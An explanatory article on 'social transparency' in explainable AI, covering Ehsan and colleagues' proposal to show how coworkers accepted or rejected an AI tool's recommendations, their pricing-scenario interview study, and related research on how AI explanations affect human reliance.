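# Social transparency: showing how other people used and judged an AI system

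## What is social transparency, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Social transparency is a proposal to show people who use an AI system at work how their colleagues handled its earlier recommendations. Next to each new recommendation, the user would see a record of who accepted or rejected earlier ones, when, why, and how things turned out. Ehsan, Liao and three colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology and IBM Research introduced the idea in 2021 in *Expanding Explainability*. They call the contents of the record the four Ws, for who did what, when and why. A past-use record is one entry, describing how one colleague handled one recommendation. The rationale is the reason the colleague gives in their own words, and the outcome is what happened afterwards, such as whether a customer signed.

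The proposal belongs to explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. Most of this research focuses on the model's inner workings. Ehsan and colleagues think that a user can understand the model well and still make a bad decision with it.

### A lost bid

In one illustrative story, a seller at a cloud software company has to prepare a bid for a major financial institution. The company has built and extensively evaluated an AI tool that recommends prices based on many factors. The seller gets a price from the tool, wonders whether to trust it, and goes through the technical explanations on the screen, which visualise the model's decision process and describe how the algorithm arrived at the price. Everything looks sound, so the seller submits the bid, but the client picks a competitor.

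Ehsan and colleagues look for the reason outside the model. Perhaps the client had an internal budget limit, a regulation applied, or a pandemic had upended the market and made a different pricing strategy necessary. Other sellers who had dealt with the tool's prices might have known the reason. A chart of the model's reasoning could not have shown any of this, because none of it went into the model.

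The story is hypothetical, though inspired by incidents that the researchers' interviewees described, and it is weak evidence. Ehsan and colleagues never establish why the client left, and even a well-judged price can lose to a rival willing to sell at a loss. Records from the seller's coworkers would have helped only if one of them had known about the obstacle and written it down. The story does clearly illustrate a possible failure in which every technical explanation is correct but the seller still lacks the fact that matters.

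### Trust and reliance

The pricing tool is an example of decision support, meaning software that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. The seller read a model explanation on the screen, which is information about how the AI reached its output. In the mock-up that Ehsan and colleagues built for their study, the model explanation lists factors behind the price, such as the cost price and the seller's quota goals.

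Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the AI will get things right, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its recommendation. They often go together, but a seller who distrusts the tool may still charge the price it recommends because a manager insists, and a seller who trusts it may overrule it for a client she has known for years.

People can rely on an AI too much or too little. If the tool recommends $100 for a client whose budget stops at $80, and the seller bids $100, that is over-reliance, or following the AI when it is wrong. If $100 is the right price but the seller bids $80 because they remember a bad recommendation from last month, that is under-reliance, and the company earns $20 less than it could have.

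Trust calibration means matching trust to how reliable the AI is, both overall and in the case at hand. The second part is much harder. A seller who knows that her pricing tool gets three prices in four right can calibrate her trust overall, but she may have no idea whether today's price is wrong. If her own guesses are worse than the tool's and she has nothing else to go on, she does best to follow it every time, even though she will over-rely on the quarter of its recommendations that are wrong. To do better, she needs information that helps her identify those recommendations.

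### What explanations did to medical students' decisions

One might hope that model explanations let users spot flaws in the AI's reasoning and reject its faulty recommendations. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 257 medical students in China.

Each student worked through 15 short cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each case, the student spread 100 percentage points over five possible medications, then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and spread the points again. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning supporting it. GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of cases, while the students scored 61.7% on a preliminary test without help. A student's accuracy was the share of points they placed on the correct medication after seeing the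 advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, all students | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong, all students | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI right, student's first choice wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong, student's first choice right | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The last row is worrying because these students had the correct answer before they saw the AI's, and the explanation made them more likely to abandon it.

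Khanna and colleagues think the cause is that a language model writes equally fluent reasoning for good and bad recommendations, while readers take fluent reasoning as a sign of accuracy. (The equal fluency is a premise of their mathematical model.) To measure the effect, they asked how accurate a student must have believed the AI to be, given how far the student's points moved. Take a student who starts with 30 points on a drug that the AI then recommends. If the AI is right 73% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four drugs, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the new figure at

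$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.73}{0.30 \times 0.73 + 0.70 \times \frac{0.27}{4}} \approx 0.82.$$

A student who jumps to 95 instead is acting as though the AI were right about 92% of the time. When the AI was right, students without an explanation behaved on average as if its accuracy were 83.9%, and students with one as if it were 88.2%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%. Students relied too much on the AI even without an explanation, and the explanation made them rely on it more, whether its advice was right or wrong.

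Explanations still raised accuracy overall, by 3.3 points, because the AI was usually right. If the gain from explaining right advice and the loss from explaining wrong advice stayed the same size, explanations would do net harm only with an AI that was right less than about 44% of the time. That threshold would be higher if the errors they cause are more harmful than the errors they prevent. The loss from explaining wrong advice also depended on the format. It was 3.1 points, and not statistically significant, when GPT-4o gave a single answer, and 6.6 points when it gave its top two answers with probabilities. Part of that gap may be a floor effect, since students who saw a single wrong answer had only 10.4% on the correct drug even without an explanation.

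Expertise seems to matter too. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations similarly helped lay people using a medical AI when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, while experienced primary-care doctors benefited either way. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations lowered the accuracy of 111 novice medical students, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. An experienced seller might therefore cope better with a persuasive wrong price than a new hire would. But these studies all concern medical questions, and Khanna and colleagues used exam-style cases with a single correct answer and explanations in fluent prose. A list of pricing factors may be less persuasive.

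Unlike the seller, who lacked a fact, the students had what they needed to choose the right drug, but a convincing argument for the wrong one misled them. Colleagues' records might help with either problem, by supplying the missing fact or by showing that someone else had rejected the same advice. But Khanna and colleagues did not test any such display, and a colleague's rationale is persuasive writing too. They cite research by Graeber and colleagues on people explaining things to one another, in which hesitations and hedges gave listeners a clue about how reliable the speaker was. It's unclear how many of those clues would remain in a typed comment under a price.

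### Why explain more than the model?

Ehsan and colleagues argue for a broader view of explanation, starting from a complaint that others had already made. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, observed that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, and urged them to study how people explain things to each other. Ehsan and colleagues draw on that literature to define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question.

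A developer may want to know why the model put out $100, and an explanation of how the model works can answer that completely. The seller wants to know why she should accept $100 for this client. An explanation of the model alone answers only part of her question, because it also helps to know whether the tool's recent prices have led to sales, whether senior people have been undercutting them to keep customers, and whether something has happened that the model has no data on. The people who use the tool have this kind of knowledge. Consequential AI systems usually have many users inside an organisation, and each of them learns things about the tool and its blind spots that the others could use.

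An obvious objection is that social transparency gives context for a decision and does not explain the AI. A seller who learns that the client can't pay more than $80 understands the client better, but not the model.

Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation of an AI system as whatever answers the user's why-question, so organisational context can be part of one. They grant that this context may at first seem to have nothing to do with explaining the system, but argue that the problem is where researchers draw the boundary of explanation.

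This reply settles how the word "explanation" is used more than it settles the dispute. Under such a broad definition, the client's annual report could count as part of an explanation of the pricing tool. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), a later restatement of the idea, presents social transparency as something that an organisation can add without changing the model, and that works whether or not the model is a black box (a system whose inner workings users cannot inspect). That is a practical advantage for a company that buys its AI from an outside vendor, but it is also what the objector would expect of information that isn't about the model's workings.

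The objection is only partly right, because some of what a past-use record contains is about the AI. If the last five sellers who charged the recommended price all lost the sale, a reader learns something about the tool's performance that no list of pricing factors would reveal. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI also needs to know about more than the model, whether or not we call the extra information an explanation. Ehsan and colleagues partly concede the objection. Towards the end of their paper, they suggest that a display might keep the account of how the AI reached its output visibly separate from the organisational material, because the people they interviewed wanted to know where to place their trust.

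The label could still matter to regulators. Khanna and colleagues point out that Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output. A log of colleagues' choices would probably not meet that requirement, however useful sellers found it.

### From watching people to watching people use an AI

The idea of showing people what others are doing is much older than its use with AI. In an office, someone who sees through a glass door that a colleague is on the phone will wait before knocking. Early collaboration software hid most such cues. In *Social Translucence*, Erickson and Kellogg, writing at IBM, proposed designing software to restore them. They wanted systems to provide visibility, awareness and accountability, meaning that people can see one another's activity, take it into account,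 and answer for their own actions because they know others can see them.

In 2002, Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg worked on a related problem, "group awareness" in software for teams whose members are in different places. Their framework, as Ehsan and colleagues summarise it, lists what team members need to know about each other: who is there, what they are doing and where. For past activity, they also need to know how and when it was done.

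The term "social transparency" comes from Stuart, Dabbish and colleagues (2012), in *Social transparency in networked information exchange*. By then people were using their real names on social networks, scrolling through feeds of friends' activities and seeing who had reused whose content, and the researchers wanted a systematic way to think about this. Their framework distinguishes the visibility of people's identities, of the content they produce, and of their interactions with each other. Earlier work had mostly dealt with what two partners could see of one another, but the framework also includes a third person on the network who can watch both of them and infer who knows whom and what counts as normal behaviour. Dabbish (2015) later summarized the general idea as users being able to follow other people's activities and their actions on artifacts.

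Observers want to learn something different when a colleague uses an AI system than when a colleague uses another shared artifact, such as a file. A programmer who sees that a colleague is editing a file learns something about the colleague, and holds off from editing it herself. A seller who sees that a colleague rejected the AI's price mainly wants to learn about the price. The rejection is indirect and ambiguous evidence, because the tool may have misjudged the market, the client may have been unusual, or the colleague may give everyone a discount. This ambiguity is a good reason for the one addition that Ehsan and colleagues make to the older lists of who, what and when, which is the colleague's own account of why.

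Stuart and colleagues were describing features that millions of people already used, but Ehsan and colleagues had to work out which features an AI tool would need before they had one to study. They therefore began with workshops and a mock-up of a pricing screen.

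## What does the display show, and how are the records kept useful?

The four workshops had 21 participants from eight technology companies, who either used AI systems or had some other stake in them. Ehsan and colleagues gave them short written stories about cybersecurity, hiring, healthcare and sales, in which someone receives an AI recommendation and wonders why they should accept it. Participants sketched screens for these stories and discussed what they would want to know about other people who used the same system.

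They soon asked who else had received recommendations and what had happened to those people. They eventually settled on the four Ws and came up with the name "4W" themselves. For the why, they proposed open-ended text to capture the nuances of a decision. Ehsan told The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, that the researchers had also considered "how" and "where" but wanted a minimal set that wouldn't overwhelm people.

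Because the researchers asked directly about other users, the workshops don't show whether anyone would have wanted this information unprompted. A separate project suggests that some people would. In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan describes a technology company that hired him because hardly any of its security analysts used an AI tool for managing firewalls, although the tool was accurate and explained its recommendations. The tool flagged open ports, which let traffic into a network and can let attackers in if people forget to close them. The analysts told Ehsan that they would take the blame if the AI was wrong. They wanted to see which colleagues had dealt with similar recommendations, what they had done, when and why.

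The same four items came up in both projects. But Ehsan worked on both, and he told The Gradient that the firewall work informed the later research, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

### The pricing screen

The researchers chose the sales story for the final mock-up because workshop participants from other fields could easily follow it. The mock-up is a picture of a screen, with no working AI behind it. The user plays a seller who has to price access-management software for a client called Scout. The screen has five blocks.

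The first block contains the AI's recommended price, $100 a month per account, and a model explanation that lists the cost price, the seller's quota goals, and what similar customers paid.

The second block shows how many teammates had received the recommendation and how many had sold at that price. Ehsan told The Gradient that one person in ten had sold at the recommended price, while *Explainable AI Reloaded* reports that more than 65% of the seller's peers had rejected it. Both could be true if, for example, seven colleagues in ten rejected the price, two charged it but lost the sale, and one sold at it.

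In that case "one in ten" would be a misleading summary of the tool's record, because seven of the ten never tried its price. One of the three who did made the sale, but three attempts are very little evidence. Even if customers accepted a price 60% of the time, three attempts would produce at most one sale about 35% of the time. Counting rejections, lost sales and successful sales separately would be more useful.

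The last three blocks are records from colleagues who had dealt with Scout on similar products. The final one is from Jess, a sales director, who rejected the recommendation and made the sale. She explains in her comment that, because of COVID-19, she offered Scout a price 10% below cost to avoid losing a profitable long-term customer.

Each record carries the four Ws through a few simple elements:

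| | Elements on the screen | What a reader can use them for |
|---|---|---|
| What | Whether the colleague accepted the recommendation; whether the sale succeeded; the summary count | Judging how the AI's prices have fared |
| Why | A free-text comment | Checking whether the same reason applies now |
| Who | Name, profile picture, job title | Deciding how much weight to give the record, and whom to ask for more |
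| When | A time stamp | Judging whether the record is still relevant |

In the later interviews, people ranked the what and the why well above the who and the when.

Jess's record is about as useful as a record can be, because it concerns the same client, comes from a senior colleague, and gives a reason that the model had no data on. The researchers wrote the records themselves, drawing on the workshop discussions, to show a range of relevant circumstances. The mock-up therefore shows what a good record can offer, but not how often a company would manage to collect one.

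In four pilot runs, people found the whole screen cluttered even though it showed only three records, so in the interviews the researchers revealed the blocks one at a time while the interviewer explained each one. That solved the problem for the study, but a seller at work would have no interviewer to explain the display.

### Finding and summarising records

This method, called scenario-based design, lets researchers study how people would use a system before anyone has worked out how to build it. Ehsan and colleagues therefore left several practical problems open, which they list towards the end of their paper.

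The first is how to find the right records. In the mock-up, all three records concern the current client. A real seller may have a new client, or an old one with dozens of records, and then someone has to decide which past cases count as similar. The researchers suggest giving users filters and letting them define similarity or pick the examples they want to see.

The easiest way to automate this would be to compare cases on the factors the model already uses, but the records are supposed to supply facts missing from those factors. Ehsan gave The Gradient an example from radiation oncology. An AI recommends a dose of radiation to a patient's left optic nerve without data showing that the patient is already blind in the right eye. If the treatment destroys the nerve, the patient loses all their sight. A search for patients with similar tumours would mostly return people with two good eyes,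 so their doctors' acceptance of the dose would be no reassurance. The doctor knows about the blind eye and could search for it, but this would help only if an earlier doctor had written down something similar.

This is a good argument for letting users define similarity. But it also lets a seller who has already decided on a discount look for colleagues who gave one. One interviewee, a human resources manager, worried about this kind of cherry-picking in hiring.

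A search doesn't need to be perfect, because readers can correct for some differences themselves. One seller saw that colleagues had gone below the recommended price, but reasoned that the client had since grown and should now pay closer to that price. She could make this adjustment because she had her colleagues' reasons as well as their decisions.

Hundreds of relevant records would be too many to read through. Ehsan and colleagues suggest using language-processing software to condense the comments or organise them by topic, and some of their interviewees asked for statistics. Any of these could hide the one record that matters. In another of Ehsan's examples for The Gradient, the AI recommends closing some ports, and an analyst called Julie can see how ten colleagues handled similar recommendations. One of them, a veteran called Bob, wrote three months ago that the ports belong to a backup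 data centre and that he had ignored the advice.

Suppose the other nine colleagues closed their ports. A summary count would be nine to one in favour of closing them, and Julie might cut off the backup. A written summary could keep Bob's point, but only if the software gave one comment more weight than nine decisions. A summary written by a language model would also probably turn a colleague's hesitant comment into confident prose, which is a drawback if Khanna and colleagues are right that readers mistake fluent reasoning for accurate reasoning.

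The firewall company did put a version of social transparency into use. Ehsan told The Gradient that his team found a way to summarise the records at a level of detail that analysts could act on, and that engagement rose from about 2% to 96% when the company added social transparency. He doesn't say what he counted as engagement or whether anything else about the tool changed at the same time. The figure also measures use rather than the quality of decisions. More use is an improvement only if the tool's advice was better than what the analysts did without it.

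Ehsan's essay for The Gradient suggests that engagement rose because the records let the analysts share accountability. Before, they had felt individually exposed when they acted on the AI's advice. If this explanation is right, a poor summary might have raised engagement almost as much as a good one.

### Checking what people write

A record's usefulness depends on the quality of its comment, and as one security analyst told the researchers, "not all whys are created equal". Ehsan and colleagues say a company can deal with this by checking comments after people write them, or by designing the form so that people write better ones.

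A better form might ask which fact the AI lacked and whether that fact is likely to change. A seller might then write that the client's budget is frozen until spring, instead of "too expensive". Some interviewees wanted to standardise the comments, but that conflicts with the workshop participants' reason for choosing free text. For example, a list of standard reasons written in 2019 would not have included a pandemic. Detailed questions also take time to answer, and an interviewee who designs software for oncology said doctors in that field are already too busy to give systems feedback.

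Reviewers can catch some faults in posted comments more easily than others. They can remove a client's confidential information, which several interviewees saw as a legal risk. To verify Bob's comment, they would have to find out what the ports are for. Jess's comment is even harder to assess, because even if everything in it is true, Scout might have stayed without the discount.

Ehsan gave The Gradient two reasons for not simply adding Bob's fact to the AI's data. The first is that datasets record the past while working practices keep changing, so something will always be missing. The second is that security firms don't want certain facts in a dataset that attackers might steal. The first reason is good, but the second is also an argument against the display, because attackers could steal Bob's comment, which contains the same secret.

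### Records from an older model

Companies update their AI systems, and some systems also adapt as people use them, so a record from March may concern a recommendation that the current model would no longer make. Ehsan and colleagues say that the display needs to flag when the model has changed in this way. The simplest way would be to store the model's version number with each record, since a time stamp helps only readers who remember when the update happened.

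An update makes only part of a record obsolete. The record of whether earlier sellers accepted the price and made the sale is evidence about the old model. Jess's comment is mostly evidence about Scout, and it goes out of date when Scout's circumstances change. A company could therefore keep the old comments and restart the summary count with each version. But the count would then be empty just after an update, when users know least about how the new model performs.

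Training the model on the records can make some of them outdated. Several interviewees proposed such training, and Ehsan told The Gradient that the firewall company does it. He considers it a major advantage, because analysts build up a training dataset while doing something already useful to them. But if the retrained model has learned to leave the backup ports alone, Bob's comment describes a mistake the AI no longer makes, and Julie may reject good advice because of it. Deleting the comment would also be risky, because the training may not have worked. The company could run the new model on Bob's old case and mark his record if the recommendation has changed.

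### Missing entries

Some organisations can't collect all four Ws, or have good reasons not to. Names raise privacy concerns and can bias readers, and busy people may not write comments. Some interviewees suggested replacing the name with a general description, such as the person's position, which would still give readers some idea of how much weight to give the record.

A missing reason is a bigger loss. Ehsan and colleagues suggest linking the old decision to relevant guidelines or documentation so that readers can work out the likely reason. This should help when a doctor followed the guideline. When she departed from it, readers can't infer her reason from it, and those are the cases where a colleague with a similar patient would most want to know the reason.

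Outcomes can also be missing. A large sale can take months to close, and an analyst who dismisses an alert may never learn whether the attack was real. When a seller rejects the AI's price, nobody finds out whether the client would have paid it. The display should mark such outcomes as unknown and include them in the total. Otherwise, if sellers log their successes promptly and never log their failures, the tool will look better than it is.

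### When to show the records

Reading records takes time. An analyst who handles 200 alerts a day and spends 20 seconds on each of three records per alert would spend more than three hours a day reading her colleagues' comments. Interviewees raised the same concern about clinics, where decisions are often urgent.

They disagreed about the remedy. The oncology designer thought users shouldn't always see the records but should be able to get back to them, especially while still building confidence in the AI. A data scientist in cybersecurity wanted the technical and social information side by side, because switching between programs takes so long that nobody would bother. People on that team were already messaging one another to ask what they had done with the AI's alerts. Both wishes could be met by keeping a short summary on the screen, with the full records one click away. Another security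 analyst described much the same arrangement, with a brief outcome up front and the reasons available to anyone interested.

Ehsan told The Gradient that social transparency does little for low-stakes decisions, such as which song to play, or for work that involves little collaboration.

If records appear only on request, users have to suspect that something is wrong before they look. The seller who lost the bid had read the technical explanations and felt confident, so she might never have clicked. A company could instead open the records automatically in doubtful cases, but it would need a way to identify those cases. The model's confidence is a poor guide, because it can be very high even when the obstacle to a sale is something the model has no data on.

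The display might do better to open colleagues' records when several of them have recently overruled the AI for the same client, even if the model's confidence is high. A seller preparing a bid for Scout would then see Jess's comment without having to look for it. This would not help the first seller to run into a new obstacle, since nobody would have written about it yet.

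## What did the interviews with the pricing scenario find?

In 2020, Ehsan et al. showed the pricing screen to 29 people in remote interviews averaging 58 minutes. Each person set a price for Scout before and after seeing the colleagues' records. Nearly all of them cut the price after seeing the records, and most became more confident in it, but it is much less clear whether the new prices were better.

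### Participants and procedure

The 29 participants worked at six companies, one of them a large international technology firm. The researchers advertised in company chat channels and then found more people through the first recruits. Everyone had to have used, designed or developed an AI system that several people work with, and they sent samples of it so the researchers could check. Sellers had little time to spare, and only eight participants worked in sales. Eleven worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare, and five in other fields such as government and human resources.

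Many of the participants made AI tools for other people to use. Four of the five healthcare participants were designers, and the fifth was a doctor who also worked as a data scientist. Their comments about doctors' needs are therefore mostly second-hand.

In each interview, the participant first discussed an AI system they knew from work and what its users needed explained. They then played the seller in the pricing scenario. After seeing only the recommended price of $100 and the model explanation, they said what price they would offer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. Ehsan told The Gradient that the team had asked experts about the $100 price, so it should have looked plausible.

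The interviewer then went through the summary count and the colleagues' records with the participant, who thought aloud. Afterwards the participant named their three main reactions, gave a new price and a new confidence rating, and ranked the four Ws by importance. They spent the rest of the hour discussing how the idea might work in the participant's own field and what could go wrong with it.

Two of the researchers separately labelled what people said in the recordings, then compared their labels until they agreed on a set of themes. These themes make up most of the findings, with the prices and ratings as supporting evidence.

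### What people did without the display

The opening conversations are useful evidence because the participants described real tools and had not yet seen the mock-up. One senior seller used an AI pricing tool that gave him a confidence level and a technical description, which he called "gibberish that the engineers will understand". He said he could use the tool only because other sellers had given him background on the potential customer.

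A participant from a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks, said analysts there often leave everything alone, even with a perfect AI. They often don't know what colleagues elsewhere are doing, and one change can have effects across the network. To the company, this is under-reliance, but an analyst who can't see the consequences of a change has a decent reason not to make it.

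These accounts support the claim that users need facts only their colleagues have, and show that people find ways to get this information. One security team kept a timeline of false alarms by hand, and another attached its incident reports to a chat channel and tagged the comments. A remote team had built a shared store of tips about particular clients.

The display would have to improve on these habits. It plausibly could for a new employee who doesn't know whom to ask, or for someone who doesn't realise there is anything to ask. But for the senior seller, a typed record might be a poor substitute for talking to the helpful colleagues he already had, because he could ask them follow-up questions.

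### Prices and confidence

After seeing the records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price and 24 raised their confidence rating. In the table, SD is the standard deviation, which measures how far the answers spread around the mean.

| | Before the records | After the records |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.7 (SD 57.2) | $73.8 (SD 15.8) |
| Mean confidence, out of 10 | 6.4 (SD 1.7) | 8.3 (SD 0.9) |

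The first mean probably overstates what a typical participant wanted to charge. Ehsan told The Gradient that most people initially agreed with the recommended price, and the large spread suggests that one or a few people named very high prices. If 28 people had said $100 and one had said $410, the mean would be $110.7 and the standard deviation about $57.6, very close to the reported figures. The real answers were surely less uniform, but a skew like this means the typical price cut may have been closer to a quarter than a third.

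A quarter is still a large price drop for a few lines of text to cause. The participants also differed much less in price and confidence at the end than at the start.

Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the records helped people set their price "more cautiously". A lower price is cautious if the main danger is losing the client, but a sales manager worried about profit margins would probably not call a discount of that size cautious. The researchers add that they did not design the study to measure the size of the effect, and that they used the figures mainly to guide their reading of the interviews.

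### The AI, the decision and the organisation

Ehsan and colleagues sort what participants got from the records into three levels of context, and claim different benefits for each.

The first level is the AI itself. Records show what the tool recommended and what people did with its recommendations. Participants felt that these records gave them a better idea of how well the tool really performed, and a designer of cybersecurity AI called it "almost like a reality check". The claimed effect is that people calibrate their trust in the tool better.

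Several participants came away trusting the AI less and themselves more. A security analyst explained that the system goes by the numbers, while the analyst now had the whole team's instincts to draw on. As a result, the analyst felt "less confident on the AI but more in myself". A tool's maker may mistake a user's confidence in a decision for trust in the tool.

The researchers also describe a second way records affect trust in the AI. Participants spoke of "transitive trust", meaning they would trust a tool more if colleagues they trusted were using it. Ehsan and colleagues connect this to earlier research on how people judge technology, which distinguishes slowly thinking through the evidence from quickly going by cues such as seniority or popularity. They think quick judgments of this kind could especially help new users.

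Seeing that colleagues accepted the AI's advice could also mislead people. The entry on the screen looks the same whether a senior analyst checked the advice or accepted it because she had 200 alerts to get through. In the second case, a newcomer learns almost nothing about the advice from her acceptance. People can come to trust a bad tool this way as easily as a good one.

At the second level, the decision, the records contain crew knowledge, "informal knowledge acquired over time through hands-on experience", such as the quirks of a particular client. (Most participants first called this "tribal knowledge". The researchers changed the term because it might offend some communities, and the participants who had used it agreed that "crew" meant the same thing.) According to Ehsan and colleagues, this knowledge gives users facts that the model lacks and similar cases for comparison, which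 should help them make better decisions and justify them to clients and supervisors.

One participant expected the lesson to carry over to the next sale, even with a different customer. A company would hope for that kind of learning, but it could go wrong here, because Jess's reason applied to Scout during the pandemic. A seller could wrongly conclude from this accurate record that the tool's prices are generally too high, and offer a discount to a new client in a good year.

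The decision level also includes permission to disagree with the AI. Most participants' employers required them to use their AI systems, and overruling one often meant filing reports and waiting for a manual review. Some felt they couldn't say no. Knowing that a colleague had said no before made it easier, and a senior security analyst said it "distributes the risk" of being blamed.

This could be valuable in a company where people can see that the AI is wrong but are too frightened to say so. But the analyst's argument also applies when the colleague is wrong. The analyst was describing the embarrassment of having blindly followed the machine, and said that even one other person who had done something similar would make you safe. By that reasoning, a record of a colleague accepting bad advice would protect the next person who accepts it. Shared blame makes people more willing to act, whether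 they accept the AI's advice or reject it.

At the third level, the organisation, participants used the records to work out what the invented company would tolerate and what it cared about. A security architect concluded from Jess's discount that "relationship matters to this company". Ehsan and colleagues think such inferences help people, especially new employees, understand what their employer expects of them.

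One director's discount is weak evidence of a company's norms, though. A cybersecurity designer reasoned that if a director could sell below cost, it must be acceptable, and they might be able to do it too. In many companies a director can approve discounts that a junior seller cannot, so a seller who copied Jess might get into trouble with a manager. A display that showed who had authorised a price would prevent the mistake.

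The researchers list two other benefits for organisations. The records show who did what and why, so a company could use them in audits or to reconstruct what happened after a cyberattack, although the analyst who made this point also saw that an employer could use them for surveillance. People can also see from the names whom to ask. One seller's reaction to the screen was to contact Jeff, whose record was the most recent, to find out what was going on.

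Ehsan and colleagues suggest that a group could over time develop a transactive memory system, in which each member knows who knows what and so doesn't need to know everything. A cybersecurity participant said that this kind of institutional memory is essential but that nobody ever writes it down, which makes newcomers hard to train. The participants had good reasons to want such a system, but hour-long interviews about an imaginary company couldn't show whether the display would produce one.

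The evidence that social transparency helps people find the right person to contact is firmer, because some participants wanted to call someone when they saw the names. This benefit also depends least on the quality of the comments, since a vague comment from Jeff is enough if it leads the seller to phone him.

### Which of the four Ws mattered most

The participants ranked the four Ws from first to fourth, so a lower mean means greater importance.

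| | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| What | 1.90 |
| Why | 1.97 |
| Who | 3.03 |
| When | 3.10 |

The what and the why were practically tied in the rankings. Their totals across 29 people differed by two places, and would have been equal if one person had swapped their first and second choices. The who and the when were just as close to each other. The two pairs were more than a full place apart on average. Ehsan recalled to The Gradient that everyone had said they couldn't live without the what, but not everyone ranked it first, or its mean rank would have been 1.00.

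Ehsan and colleagues attribute the order to how people read the information. People first wanted to know what had happened, and if the outcome was interesting, they wanted to know why. The overall order stayed the same when participants ranked the four Ws again for their own fields, with some variation between fields.

Participants ranked the "who" third, which is odd given how much they made of Jess being a director. Her title was part of why they felt allowed to discount and why they drew conclusions about the company's values from what she did. People may not notice how much a name or job title influences them, or may not like to say so. The ranking measures what people think matters to them, so a company that dropped the "who" because of it might find that the records lost more of their effect than expected.

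### Would it work in cybersecurity and healthcare?

After the pricing exercise, the interviewer gave participants a definition of social transparency and some vocabulary for discussing it, and asked how it might work in their own fields.

The cybersecurity participants all said they were frustrated at not knowing how their peers used the AI's recommendations. They thought social transparency would be most useful in the ticketing systems where analysts decide whether to escalate an alert. The AI in these systems raises many false alarms, and one analyst said newcomers escalate everything because they are afraid. Newcomers could learn which alerts to leave alone from records of how experienced colleagues had handled similar ones.

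This looks like a more promising setting than sales. Similar alerts come up often, so useful records would build up quickly, whereas a seller might price software for Scout once a year. The risk is that a newcomer dismisses a real attack because it resembles false alarms her seniors dismissed. Escalating every alert wastes time and annoys clients, but it doesn't let that attack through.

One senior analyst used an AI trained on North American data to serve international clients. The clients' laws differed, and so did what they counted as a threat, since something harmless to one company could breach another's system. The analyst hoped that records could adapt the standard tool to each client. Records could do this if they came from people who knew the client. If most came from staff who handle North American clients, the display would repeat the tool's bias under those colleagues' names.

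The healthcare participants thought that records could help doctors review one another's work and train across specialties. The doctor among them said that doctors need explanations most when the AI's recommendation conflicts with their own view. This suggests that a colleague's record would be worth reading mainly in those cases, so busy doctors wouldn't have to read one for every patient.

A designer of oncology software compared the records to a tumour board, a meeting in which specialists discuss difficult cancer cases and agree on a treatment. The records appeal to doctors for a similar reason, since doctors already take colleagues' experience with similar patients seriously. But specialists on a tumour board discuss the current patient and can ask questions and change their minds, whereas a record describes someone else's patient, and its author may have moved to another hospital. The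 designer seems to have seen this difference, because one use they described was finding and contacting doctors who had treated similar patients.

The human resources manager who worried about cherry-picking also feared groupthink, and several participants worried about privacy or the effort of writing comments.

The participants' enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat because of how the interviewer obtained it. A researcher had just spent much of an hour taking them through a well-made example and had then given them a definition to work with. A data scientist in cybersecurity, a self-described expert in explainability, said this was the first time they had thought about it from a social perspective. Ehsan and colleagues take this surprise as a sign that the field has thought about explanation too narrowly. That may be right, but people often like a new idea when its inventors explain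 it to them, at least during the conversation.

The complaints about existing tools are better evidence than the approval of the new one, because some analysts had already put work into solving the problem by keeping their own records of false alarms.

### Better judgment or imitation?

Everyone in the study saw the same invented records, and both the summary count and Jess's comment pointed to a price below $100. No comparison group set a second price without seeing the records, so some of the change could have come from having a second chance to think, with an interviewer present who was clearly interested in the effect of the new information. That is unlikely to explain all of the change, because 26 of the 29 people changed their price in the same direction. The records almost certainly influenced the price, but it is hard to say whether that influence was good.

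The pricing scenario has no correct answer, unlike the medical cases that Khanna and colleagues used. Suppose the software costs the company $60 a month per account. A sale at $100 then earns $40 and a sale at $74 earns $14, so the lower price earns more on average only if Scout is almost three times as likely to accept it. Even a sale at a loss could make sense if keeping Scout is worth a lot in later years, as Jess argued. Scout is fictional, so the study can't establish how likely it was to accept either price.

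One would expect lower prices and higher confidence if the records had improved people's judgment. A seller who learns that the pandemic has put a valued client at risk has a good reason to charge less, and knowing more gives her a good reason to be surer of her price. On this reading, the participants' prices converged because everyone had learned the same relevant facts.

The same pattern would appear if people had ignored the reasons and copied what their colleagues charged. Someone who did this would also lower the price, and would probably feel surer because other people agreed with them. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, argues that a person's confidence tracks how widely others share the decision, rather than how accurate it is. Copying also makes prices converge at least as well as learning does.

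A seller might also have cut the price because a director had gone lower and nobody could blame her for doing the same. Her confidence rating could have risen because the decision felt safer for her, even if she still suspected that $100 was right.

Participants' confidence might have risen without the records. Richard Gonzalez, a researcher at the University of Michigan, describes three studies he published with Heath in 1995, in which people became more overconfident in their knowledge when they interacted with other decision makers. The results best fitted the explanation that having to justify a choice to others makes people surer of it. In the pricing study, participants thought aloud in front of an interviewer and gave their main reactions before they rated their confidence a second time.

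The participants' comments don't settle whether they were using other people's reasons or following their example. Some clearly used the reasons, like the seller who thought Scout had grown since the earlier discounts and should now pay more. Others said Jess's discount gave them permission to offer one, and the same person could easily do both.

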